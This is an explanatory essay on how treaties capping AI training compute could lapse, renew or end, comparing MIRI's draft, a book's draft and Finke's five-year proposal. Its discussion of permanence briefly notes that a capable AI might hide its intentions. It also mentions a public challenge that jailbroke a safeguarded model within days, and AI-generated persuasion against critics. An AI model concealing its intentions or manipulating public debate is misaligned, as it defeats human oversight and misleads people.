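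The paper also suggests conditions for lifting the ban, including strong controls on misuse, a single AI project under global monitoring, and a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). But these conditions appear in the paper's discussion, not in the draft agreement's articles on amendment and duration. The United States and China could therefore lift the ban without meeting any of the conditions, or keep it after meeting all of them.

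The size of the cap is easier to change than the text of the agreement. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. A technical body under the Council may change that figure, but either Council member can veto the change. On the most natural reading, a change takes effect if neither member vetoes it, so the cap could rise tenfold without a vote.

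By default, the cap on training computation stays the same, but its effect will weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that needs a hundred times the cap today would fit under it in a little over four years. The draft therefore also bans research that makes training more efficient, though Scher and colleagues accept that such a ban would be hard to verify.

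The technical body's director-general could tighten the rules immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. For example, if a researcher discovered a much cheaper way to train models and the director-general cut the cap to 10²³ operations on 1 March, the old cap would return on 31 March unless the United States and China both approved the cut. Emergency limits therefore expire by default, even though the treaty has no end date, and either government can let one lapse by not approving it.

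The Council must also agree on a budget, and on a new director-general at least every eight years. Either government could weaken enforcement by withholding its consent, much as Russia's veto closed the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

### Leaving without the chips

A party could withdraw on twelve months' notice under the usual extraordinary events clause. During that year it would have to move its AI chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory, to a place under Council-approved control, or disable them permanently. The duty covers any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After leaving, the state could still face cyberattacks or military strikes on its AI hardware if there was credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

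Scher and colleagues say that the duty to give up chips goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. This duty would be hardest to enforce against the critical parties. If the United States gave notice, the Council members overseeing the removal of its chips would be China and the United States itself. A government that wanted to leave so it could train larger models would probably refuse to cooperate, and the others would then have to decide whether to use force against a nuclear power.

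The paper suggests that negotiators who want a stronger barrier could build one into the hardware. Factories could fit every new chip with a lock that requires continuing approval from several parties. If a state left, the others could stop approving its licences, and its chips would stop working. The ban would still have no end date, but the licences would expire, so a departing state would lose its computing power if the others did nothing.

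### A larger council without vetoes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same cap, unlimited duration and exit rules as the MIRI team's draft, but the two drafts give different states the power to change them.

An amendment needs support from a third of the parties before the others must consider it, and every party must then accept it. But if the Executive Council recommends an amendment, it takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Suppose a hundred parties all favour an amendment, but each has a 10 percent chance of never replying. If acceptance requires a reply, the chance that all hundred accept is about 0.003 percent, whereas under the 90-day rule the amendment is certain to pass because no party would reject it.

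The book's draft makes the cap itself much easier to change. Its Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that serve two-year terms. It decides most matters by majority, and ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to adopt a new cap proposed by the treaty's secretariat, even if the United States and China voted against it. A majority could also keep an emergency change in force after its thirty days. Exempting one activity from the cap, such as training for self-driving cars, takes two-thirds of the Council, so raising the cap for everyone could be easier.

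Majority voting makes it easier to tighten the cap when algorithms improve, which the two-member Council would find hard. But it would also let six governments loosen the cap, or tighten it against the wishes of both critical parties. A critical party that kept losing such votes would have a strong reason to leave. The MIRI team's version avoids that problem by giving each critical party a veto.

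### Five years, then a decision

Finke proposes an agreement with an expiry date. For five years, the NATO countries and China would cap the computing power used to train AI. During that time, they would set up a new organization to propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties accepted the conditions, the cap would rise in steps as the organization found that developers and governments had met them. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

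If the parties do nothing further, the cap therefore ends after five years unless they have accepted the conditions, in which case it stays in place. A government that wants the cap to end can reject every condition and refuse an extension. One that wants to keep it has an incentive to get strict conditions accepted before the five years are up. Finke suggests that a named group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity looked unlikely. That would stop a small state from holding up the deal, but the group would surely include the United States and China.

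States could also leave Finke's agreement on four months' notice. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that buys enough chips to catch up and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period the outsider could catch up before the signatories were free to leave. The MIRI team's agreement instead requires twelve months' notice, to give inspectors time to remove the departing state's chips. That state would then lack the chips to respond to an outside rival.

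| | MIRI team's draft | Book's draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody acts | The ban continues | The ban continues | The cap ends after five years |
| Who can raise the cap | A technical body, unless the United States or China objects | A majority of a fifteen-member Council | A new organization, after the parties accept its conditions |
| How a state leaves | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its chips | 12 months' notice, and it gives up its chips | 4 months' notice |

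### Grading the ways to end a limit

Before making this recommendation, Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them set a test that, once met, would end the whole treaty. Their final clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is one of the stricter examples, because a state at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends.

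The survey is small and leaves out some closer precedents, such as the UN embargo on Iraq, which had disarmament conditions, although the Security Council's members never agreed that Iraq had met them. Finke also cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty as a reason to leave out a withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI. That lesson is doubtful because the treaty let any party end it for everyone, as Japan did.

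Finke then grades seven ways of loosening or ending a limit against four criteria. Accuracy means the rule loosens the limit when the danger has actually fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell whether a condition has been met. The other two criteria are how much freedom of action states keep and whether earlier treaties offer a successful precedent.

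| Way of loosening or ending | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
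| Greater preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new body sets later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy because the date arrives whether or not AI has become safer. "Preparedness" covers safety research and society's readiness for effects such as cyberattacks and job losses. It is the only option that scores high on accuracy, but nobody has yet worked out how to measure it.

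Some conditions also give a single actor the power to keep the limit in place. If the cap could rise only after a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident. If it could rise only once a global AI project existed, a country whose membership was essential could block the increase by staying out.

Finke ranks accuracy as the most important criterion, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less frightened governments would probably give more weight to sovereignty and precedent, which would favour a plain time limit.

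The recommended option, to let a new body set the conditions later, has no grade for accuracy because its accuracy depends on what the body proposes. So the table can't show that Finke's proposal is better than the alternatives. The case for it is that nobody can write a good test today, and that an end date protects a wary government if the eventual test turns out to be bad.

### Who judges the condition

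In October 2025 tens of thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to the 2026 conference version of Scher and colleagues' paper, the ban was to last until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control.

A ban of this kind could be hard to end, even though it sounds temporary, because countries may disagree about whether its conditions have been met. Suppose a treaty copied the wording, and a survey then found that 70 percent of AI researchers thought superintelligence could be built safely. The United States might call that a broad consensus, while China pointed to the other 30 percent. "Public buy-in" is even vaguer, because the phrase doesn't specify whose public counts or how much support is enough. If the treaty names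 nobody to settle the dispute, the ban stays until all the parties agree that it is over.

A condition-based ending is therefore a vote-to-end design, and who votes matters most. If two-thirds of the parties must agree that the condition is met, governments that distrust AI for any reason can vote no and say the evidence is insufficient. Anti-whaling governments did much the same after scientists produced a safe formula for catch limits.

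If experts decide when to lift the ban, the dispute shifts to who those experts are. Suppose the United States and China each choose six members of a twelve-person panel, and lifting the ban takes nine votes. Any four members can then keep the ban in place, so each government can still have a veto if it picks its experts carefully. Finke adds that governments might not want to join if the panel could overrule them. For example, the panel might focus on the risk of extinction while a government worried more about unemployment, or the panel might be more cautious than the governments that appointed it.

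Narrower technical tests would leave less to argue about, and Finke discusses several. One would require an AI system that withstands determined attempts to make it produce harmful output. In a 2025 test of this kind by Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, people spent about 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none broke through on all ten test cases. The developers then opened the challenge to the public, and several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had used the first result as its condition for raising the cap, the cap would have risen just before the public challenge undermined the evidence for raising it. The parties would then have needed a new agreement to restore the lower cap, unless the treaty had a clause like the one that restored the sanctions on Iran.

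Drafters can also decide what happens after the judge rules. The 2025 statement rules out lifting the ban before the condition is met, but doesn't require anyone to lift it afterwards. A treaty could instead end the ban 90 days after the panel finds that the condition has been met, unless two-thirds of the parties vote to keep it. The condition would be the same, but supporters of the ban, rather than its opponents, would have to act.

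### Limits with a stated length

Some proposals give a length of time instead of a condition. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. An open letter in March 2023 asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did.

Negotiators could treat 20 years as an end date, so that the ban would lapse in 2047 unless the parties renewed it. Or they could treat it as a minimum, so that the parties could not vote on lifting the ban before 2047 and it would continue after that until they lifted it. The phrase "at least" in the 2023 letter suggests a minimum. Scher and colleagues do not specify a length because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

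### What governments and companies have agreed so far

No government has accepted a cap on training. In September 2026 leaders of AI companies called for slower development, and Anthropic announced a delay in its training. Treaty defaults on renewal and termination don't apply to such voluntary steps, because a company can speed up again without asking anyone. At the World Economic Forum earlier that year, according to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but questioned whether an international agreement was feasible.

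On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on AI, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American government as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". Neither quoted passage gives the dialogue a term, a renewal rule or a procedure for ending it. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

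A dialogue like this ends, without formal notice or a vote, if neither government schedules another meeting. For now, a lapse would not release anyone from a limit. Before the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow development.

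After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the news aggregator BigGo Finance reported in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails", but did not explain what these were. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This limit covers only how armed forces use AI, and the AsiaOne report mentions no end date. Like the SALT limits after 1977, it could last until a leader publicly abandons it, but a government could also quietly ignore it, since nobody has described any way to check compliance.

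MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement suggests how governments might get from talks like these to a treaty. The United States and China would begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. After these steps, they would negotiate limits on training that each could verify. The incident channel would therefore come early, and the two governments would not have to choose an ending clause until they started negotiating the limits.

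## How each design would work for limits on AI

Suppose the United States and China do reach a treaty, and it is the hypothetical forty-state cap on training runs, with its first renewal window in 2031. The claims below about that year are inferences from how governments have treated earlier limits and from what researchers know about AI. The probabilities again come from the illustrative survival model.

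### The cap in 2031

In this scenario, the cap has worked so far. Companies still run their existing models, inspectors watch the largest data centres, and nobody has caught anyone cheating. The president who signed for the United States left office in January 2029. The next administration's security advisers want to keep the cap, but its economic advisers think it slows the country's growth. China would prefer to keep the cap.

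Under the expiry clause, the American president has to agree on an extension with Beijing and, unless the treaty already contains an option to extend, get approval from two-thirds of the Senate. Opponents only have to cause delay, which they can do by asking for another study or a better offer from China, without saying that they want larger models. The most likely outcome is probably a short extension in the last weeks of 2031, like the one that prolonged the trade truce, followed by another deadline a few months later.

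Under tacit renewal, a divided administration lets the 30 June notice deadline pass, and the cap continues to the end of 2036. Opponents have to persuade the president to send a letter that Beijing, American allies and voters would read as the start of a race. The president might still threaten to send it in order to get a higher cap.

Under the vote-to-end clause, the cap stays in force after 2031 unless the parties vote to end it, and probably nobody will propose a vote. American companies that want the cap gone would need Beijing's help to win one. If this version also lets a state leave on twelve months' notice, they would do better to lobby Washington for withdrawal, or for exemptions and a generous definition of a training run.

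| Washington in 2031 | Expiry | Tacit renewal | Vote-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the cap | Extension, perhaps late | Continues | Continues |
| Divided | Short extension, or a lapse | Continues | Continues |
| Determined to end it | Ends in December 2031 | Notice by June, then ends for the United States | Notice, then ends for the United States a year later |

The clause makes the most difference in the middle row. A determined president ends the American part of the cap under all three clauses.

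### Two governments and no tie-breaker

In practice, the cap lasts as long as the United States and China both consent to it, so the votes of the other thirty-eight states matter less than the treaty's text suggests. If the United States and China both want the cap lifted but find only 26 of the 27 votes they need, they can leave the treaty. If 27 other states lift it against their wishes, the two can keep the same limit by a separate agreement.

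When the two powers disagree, no obvious procedure can settle the matter. This problem has already come up over *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that this nonprofit research group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Under its plan, each power would place its data centres where, if it broke the deal, the other could destroy them. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has no rule for ordinary disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. The critique argues that the plan lacks a rule because a procedure that suited one power would tend not to suit the other, and neither would give third countries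 the deciding vote.

One of the scenario's authors replied that openness about research, plus each side's ability to destroy the other's computing, would still be better than today's situation, and invited proposals for something better. That may be true, but the default would still decide what happens if the two governments disagreed. Both would know this when negotiating the clause, so they would probably bargain over it as hard as over the cap itself.

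It is less clear which country would want an end date. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. But an equal cap would narrow the American lead, because neither country could train anything above it. *AI 2040* assumes that before the deal the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 8 percent, so the United States would have the advantage in a race that began soon after the deal lapsed. On those numbers, Washington would want an end date and could use it as leverage. If Washington expected Chinese chipmaking to catch up by 2031, it might oppose an end date and Beijing might want one.

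A third government could also become critical before the first renewal. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would hold until the next country caught up, probably in a couple of years. In the survival model, a third critical party lowers the chance of surviving one window to 37 percent for an expiring cap and 55 percent for a self-renewing one.

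### A fixed number that loosens every year

The cap counts the operations used in training, but governments care about what the resulting model can do. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run at the cap at the end of 2031 would produce a model that would have needed 243 times the cap in January 2027. At the fastest, it would have needed almost 800 million times the cap. The gap between these figures mostly reflects how uncertain the rate is.

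The draft treaty from MIRI, where Barnett works, also requires approval and monitoring for training runs that are below its cap but above 10²² operations. If efficiency triples every year, after five years a company could match a model trained at today's cap with about 4 × 10²¹ operations, and it would not have to tell anyone. The draft bans efficiency research to prevent this, and Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would need a similar restriction.

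Progress under a cap might be slower than the historical rates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, and finds that the gain depends heavily on the size of the run. For runs of about 10¹⁶ operations, it may have been only twentyfold, less than the gain from better chips. Those runs are far smaller than any the cap would forbid, so the result only hints that stopping runs from growing would also stop some of the efficiency gains. The paper also attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 computing levels to one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models. Another such invention could make a cap obsolete between two reviews.

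Under tacit renewal and vote-to-end, the number in the treaty stays the same if the parties do nothing, so the limit weakens without anyone deciding that it should. Under expiry, the parties have to reopen the text, which gives supporters a chance to lower the number and opponents a chance to refuse. A cap of 10²⁴ operations could bind the United States and China through four renewals, making it permanent in practice, while companies trained increasingly capable models under it. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett points out that 10²⁴ operations cost only about $1 million at the time, and that on one estimate of the brain's computing power, they should eventually be enough to train a human-level AI.

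Drafters could make the cap fall by default, for example by two-thirds every January unless both governments agreed to hold it. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the limit would stay equally strict. If it improved sixtyfold, the cap would still loosen by a factor of twenty each year. And if the research ban worked so well that efficiency stood still, the cap would outlaw models that everybody had considered harmless when they signed. The parties could instead adjust the cap each year to match measured efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates by looking for newer models that match older ones with less computation, and a treaty body could do the same. Whoever ran the measurements would have great power over the cap, and a government that distrusted them might not sign.

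### Racing before the date

Much of the preparation for a race would be legal while the cap was in force. A company could buy chips to run its existing models, secure electricity, collect training data and test new methods in small training runs. At midnight on 31 December 2031, it could switch the same chips to a much larger run. Finke suggests that the agreement might also have to cover such preparations, which would make it harder to enforce. Finke adds that a known end date gives everyone who wants to influence the renewal the same date to plan around.

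A rough calculation with invented sums shows how the clause changes a company's incentive to prepare for the cap to lapse. Suppose a company would have to spend $10 billion to be ready on the first day after a lapse, and would lose $50 billion if it wasn't ready and a rival was. Preparing is worth the money if the chance of a lapse is above 20 percent. In the survival model with *f* at 0.9, the chance that the cap ends at its first window is 48 percent under expiry, 33 percent under tacit renewal and 3 percent under vote-to-end, or about 13 percent if an outvoted party sometimes leaves. The company would therefore prepare under expiry and tacit renewal, but not under vote-to-end. After spending the $10 billion, it would also lobby harder against renewal, and the Chinese government would see the new data centres and wonder whether to wait.

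A notice period helps a little because it prevents surprise. Under tacit renewal, a government that wants to race has to tell its rival by the end of June, so the rival also gets six months to prepare. With an expiring cap, neither side has to announce anything, and each can say until December that it hopes for an extension.

The damage from a lapse probably grows with the age of the limit. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, makes this argument about *AI 2040*, a scenario that would pause most software progress from about 2030 while the world's stock of AI chips kept growing, roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The paper calculates that if the deal then broke down and AI systems began to improve themselves, the process would run 25 times faster in 2033 than if there had been no deal, and about 600 times faster in 2040.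 At the 2040 speed, a process that would have taken a year could be over in a day. The calculation rests on the scenario's assumption that ten times more computing makes the process five times faster, which nobody can check yet. But a lapse of the forty-state cap would also grow more dangerous with time if the cap limits training runs and not chip production.

Forethought leans towards restricting hardware first and letting software advance slowly. Governments could later allow more chips if they changed their minds, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does.

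### Companies and inspectors

AI companies would have a lot at stake in 2031. Peter Barnett expects them to lobby against restraint, partly because people who rise to lead them tend to believe in the benefits of building advanced AI. The companies could also use their own systems for persuasion, and he mentions one company that has apparently funded an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. Investors who had paid for data centres expecting models to keep improving would also oppose restraint. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips.

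The companies might not all want the same thing, however, and some of their leaders were already calling for a slower pace in 2026. By 2031, a company with unusually efficient methods might favor a cap, since rivals could not catch up by spending more. Chipmakers might not mind much if customers kept buying chips to run existing models. An expiry clause suits a lobby that is divided or embarrassed, because a few companies can slow down an extension without any of them asking for the cap to end. To end the cap under tacit renewal, they would have to ask for a letter from the president, and reporters would want to know who had asked.

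Inspectors have the opposite interest. An agency whose several hundred staff depend on the cap for their jobs would also write the reports that governments read before deciding whether to keep it. Without lying, the agency could find one more risk that needed study, and there would probably always be one. Finke likewise warns that somebody may spend resources on keeping an agreement in place after safe development has become possible. Under expiry, the agency has to win a public argument every five years, whereas under vote-to-end it only has to prevent two governments from agreeing to end the cap. Both governments pay its budget, which limits its influence. As a precaution, a separate panel could judge whether the danger had fallen, leaving the inspectors to count chips.

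### The dispute over permanence

Some writers fear that a temporary limit would never end. Matthew Barnett divides earlier moratoriums into those that scientists or governments soon lifted, such as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA research, and those that became lasting bans, such as the ones on human cloning. In 2023 he estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would delay advanced AI by more than ten years.

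He sees several reasons why a short pause might be extended. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI is safe, because a capable system might hide its intentions, so a government that demanded proof could wait for decades. People who fear for their jobs could push to extend a pause that began as a safety measure. The longer the pause, the bigger the jump in AI ability when it ends, which makes each later government more nervous about ending it. His main example is Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, which turned into a full phase-out.

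The history is more mixed than this suggests. Germany had already passed a nuclear phase-out law in 2002 and had postponed the phase-out only months before the accident, so the moratorium returned the country to an earlier policy. Barnett also lists the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that governments later wrote into law, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, two years before the test ban treaty.

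Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worries about a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He compares the decision to go ahead to getting into cold water, where a swimmer who has resolved to go in keeps thinking "not yet". Delay can also become endless when every decision-maker is consistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, they will always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same preference will have replaced them. Bostrom thinks that competition would usually prevent endless delay, and that the risk is greatest when one international body has wide discretion over timing. An executive council that can keep a ban in place by failing to agree is close to such a body.

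For Bostrom, delay costs lives, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. His basic model asks how long people alive today should want to wait. The best delay, in years, is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the chance that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. The death rate is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. Bostrom sets them at one in 40 and one in 1,400 a year. If the chance of killing everyone falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months when *p* is 20 percent and about nine years when *p* is 50 percent.

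The formula can also support a long halt. If the danger starts at 95 percent and falls by only 2 percent a year, the best wait is 28 years. Much of the disagreement with MIRI is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast safety research can go. The rest is about whose interests count. Bostrom acknowledges that the model leaves out future generations. Matthew Barnett recalls that Bostrom included them in an essay two decades earlier, and concluded that a delay of over ten million years might be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Bostrom also notes that *p* can stand for the share of humanity that dies. Under the simplest version of his model, a launch that was certain to kill 96 percent of people would then be acceptable if the rest could expect to live 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would agree to that. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström,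 who is 58 and doubts his chances of reaching 65 if the race continues, calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent.

Advocates of a halt fear that it would lapse before anyone had solved the safety problem. Their best reply to Barnett and Bostrom is that governments can lift a cap that has lasted too long but cannot undo a training run. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Peter Barnett notes that the leading open models take up about a terabyte, that ordinary training leaves copies on many machines, and that nobody can prove to a rival that every copy is gone. After a lapse of a few months, governments might have to police the use of AI on small computers everywhere instead of watching a few large sites. This view implies a vote-to-end design, in which both critical parties must agree to lift the cap.

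The strongest counterargument is that overlong limits also do irreversible harm. People die while waiting for advanced AI, and a limit that breaks down late may do so more dangerously than one that lapses early, for the reasons Forethought gives. In the extreme case, Bostrom writes, a pause could hold until people can build dangerous models on consumer hardware, which nobody can control. So a durable cap is worth having only if it lasts until AI is safe. This view implies an expiry design with a short term. Bostrom doesn't recommend any policy based on his models, but he sees some promise in the United States and China suspending large training runs for a fixed period when dangerous systems are close, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

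The survival model estimates both the risk that a cap ends too soon and the risk that it outlives its purpose. If safety takes thirty years, a cap that expires every five years needs five renewals in a row and has about a 4 percent chance of getting them. A vote-to-end cap that nobody can leave has an 85 percent chance of lasting that long. But suppose that safety research succeeds by 2031 and each government then has an 80 percent chance of wanting the cap lifted. Both governments have to want this and act on it, so the vote-to-end cap has a 48 percent chance of outliving its purpose. An expiring cap has the same chance of lapsing at its first window if each government has an 80 percent chance of favouring renewal.

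The AI Futures Project takes a middle position. According to *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, the group wants a treaty that slows the race while research on controlling AI continues, but sees drawbacks in a complete and permanent pause. Several replies to Matthew Barnett's essay similarly argue that a pause doesn't have to be indefinite to provide most of its value. One commenter compares it to a stop button, which governments might never press but couldn't build in time if they waited until they needed it.

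### Mixed designs

None of the plain designs deals with both fears, so drafters might combine them. The assessments here are again inference.

**Tacit renewal with scheduled reviews.** The Arctic fisheries agreement already works roughly like this. For AI, the treaty could renew every five years unless a party objected, and the parties could meet every year to reset the cap. This would keep the cap up to date better than tacit renewal alone, provided that the cap falls by default when a review ends in deadlock. If the old cap stayed in place instead, a government that wanted a looser limit would only have to block agreement. The reviews would make governments only slightly less willing to sign, because each could still leave at the next renewal. The main weakness is that governments could use each annual meeting to demand something unrelated, such as rare earths or chips.

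**A threshold for continuing that rises over time.** Support from a third of the parties might be enough to keep the cap at the first window, rising to half and then three-quarters at later ones. Supporters would then need stronger evidence of danger the longer the limit lasted, which addresses the fear that it would become entrenched. With two critical parties, however, only two thresholds are possible, support from either government or from both. If the cap ends in the first two windows only when both governments act to end it, and continues in the next two only when both act to renew it, it has a 25 percent chance of surviving all four windows in the model, compared with 7 percent under expiry and 88 percent under vote-to-end. Governments that worry about permanence would find it easier to sign, but those that worry about a lapse would see that the hardest test comes last, when chips have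 accumulated and a breakdown would do the most damage. Companies would also know years ahead when to start preparing.

**Short first terms followed by longer ones.** A government that doubts whether inspections will work might accept a one-year cap but refuse a ten-year one. If the first year went well, the cap could renew for two years and then for five. This schedule has three renewal windows in its first eight years, while a single eight-year term has one. With tacit renewal, the extra windows cut the cap's odds of survival from 67 to 30 percent if governments form a new opinion each time, but only to 64 percent if their opinions never change. The schedule also puts most of the risk early, when a lapse would release fewer stored-up chips and ideas. But a one-year term gives everyone a reason to start preparing for its end straight away, and the long later terms bring back the worry about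 permanence. Bostrom adds that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have been useful.

A gradual schedule could make the end of the limits less abrupt. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* (2025) proposes that all leading companies follow one timetable for training, evaluation and approval, with access to markets as the reward for complying. Under a treaty with such a timetable, the cap could rise by a modest step after each approved round. A company that prepared for the next step would gain one step at most, so companies would have less reason to race. But both governments would have to trust the evaluators, and advocates of a halt would object to planning increases on the assumption that each larger model will be safe enough.

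**Different defaults for the cap and for verification.** The cap could expire after five years while the chip registry, inspections and data exchange continued until both governments voted to end them. If the cap lapsed, each side could still see whether the other had begun a large training run, and they could restore the cap without rebuilding the verification system. Peter Barnett argues that governments need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, and that losing track of hardware is difficult to reverse. Inspectors would also keep their jobs whether or not the cap was renewed, so they would have no personal stake in renewing it.

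The drawback is that governments would accept permanent inspection in exchange for a temporary limit. China might see inspection as a way for the United States to map Chinese data centres, and the Pentagon would have the same worry about inspectors from Beijing. Ordinary users have reason to worry too. The critique of *AI 2040* warns that a system which can monitor most AI computing would let governments read much of what passes through it, including business plans and political advice. Drafters could reduce the problem by limiting permanent inspection to where chips are and how much training they do, and by letting the more intrusive checks expire with the cap.
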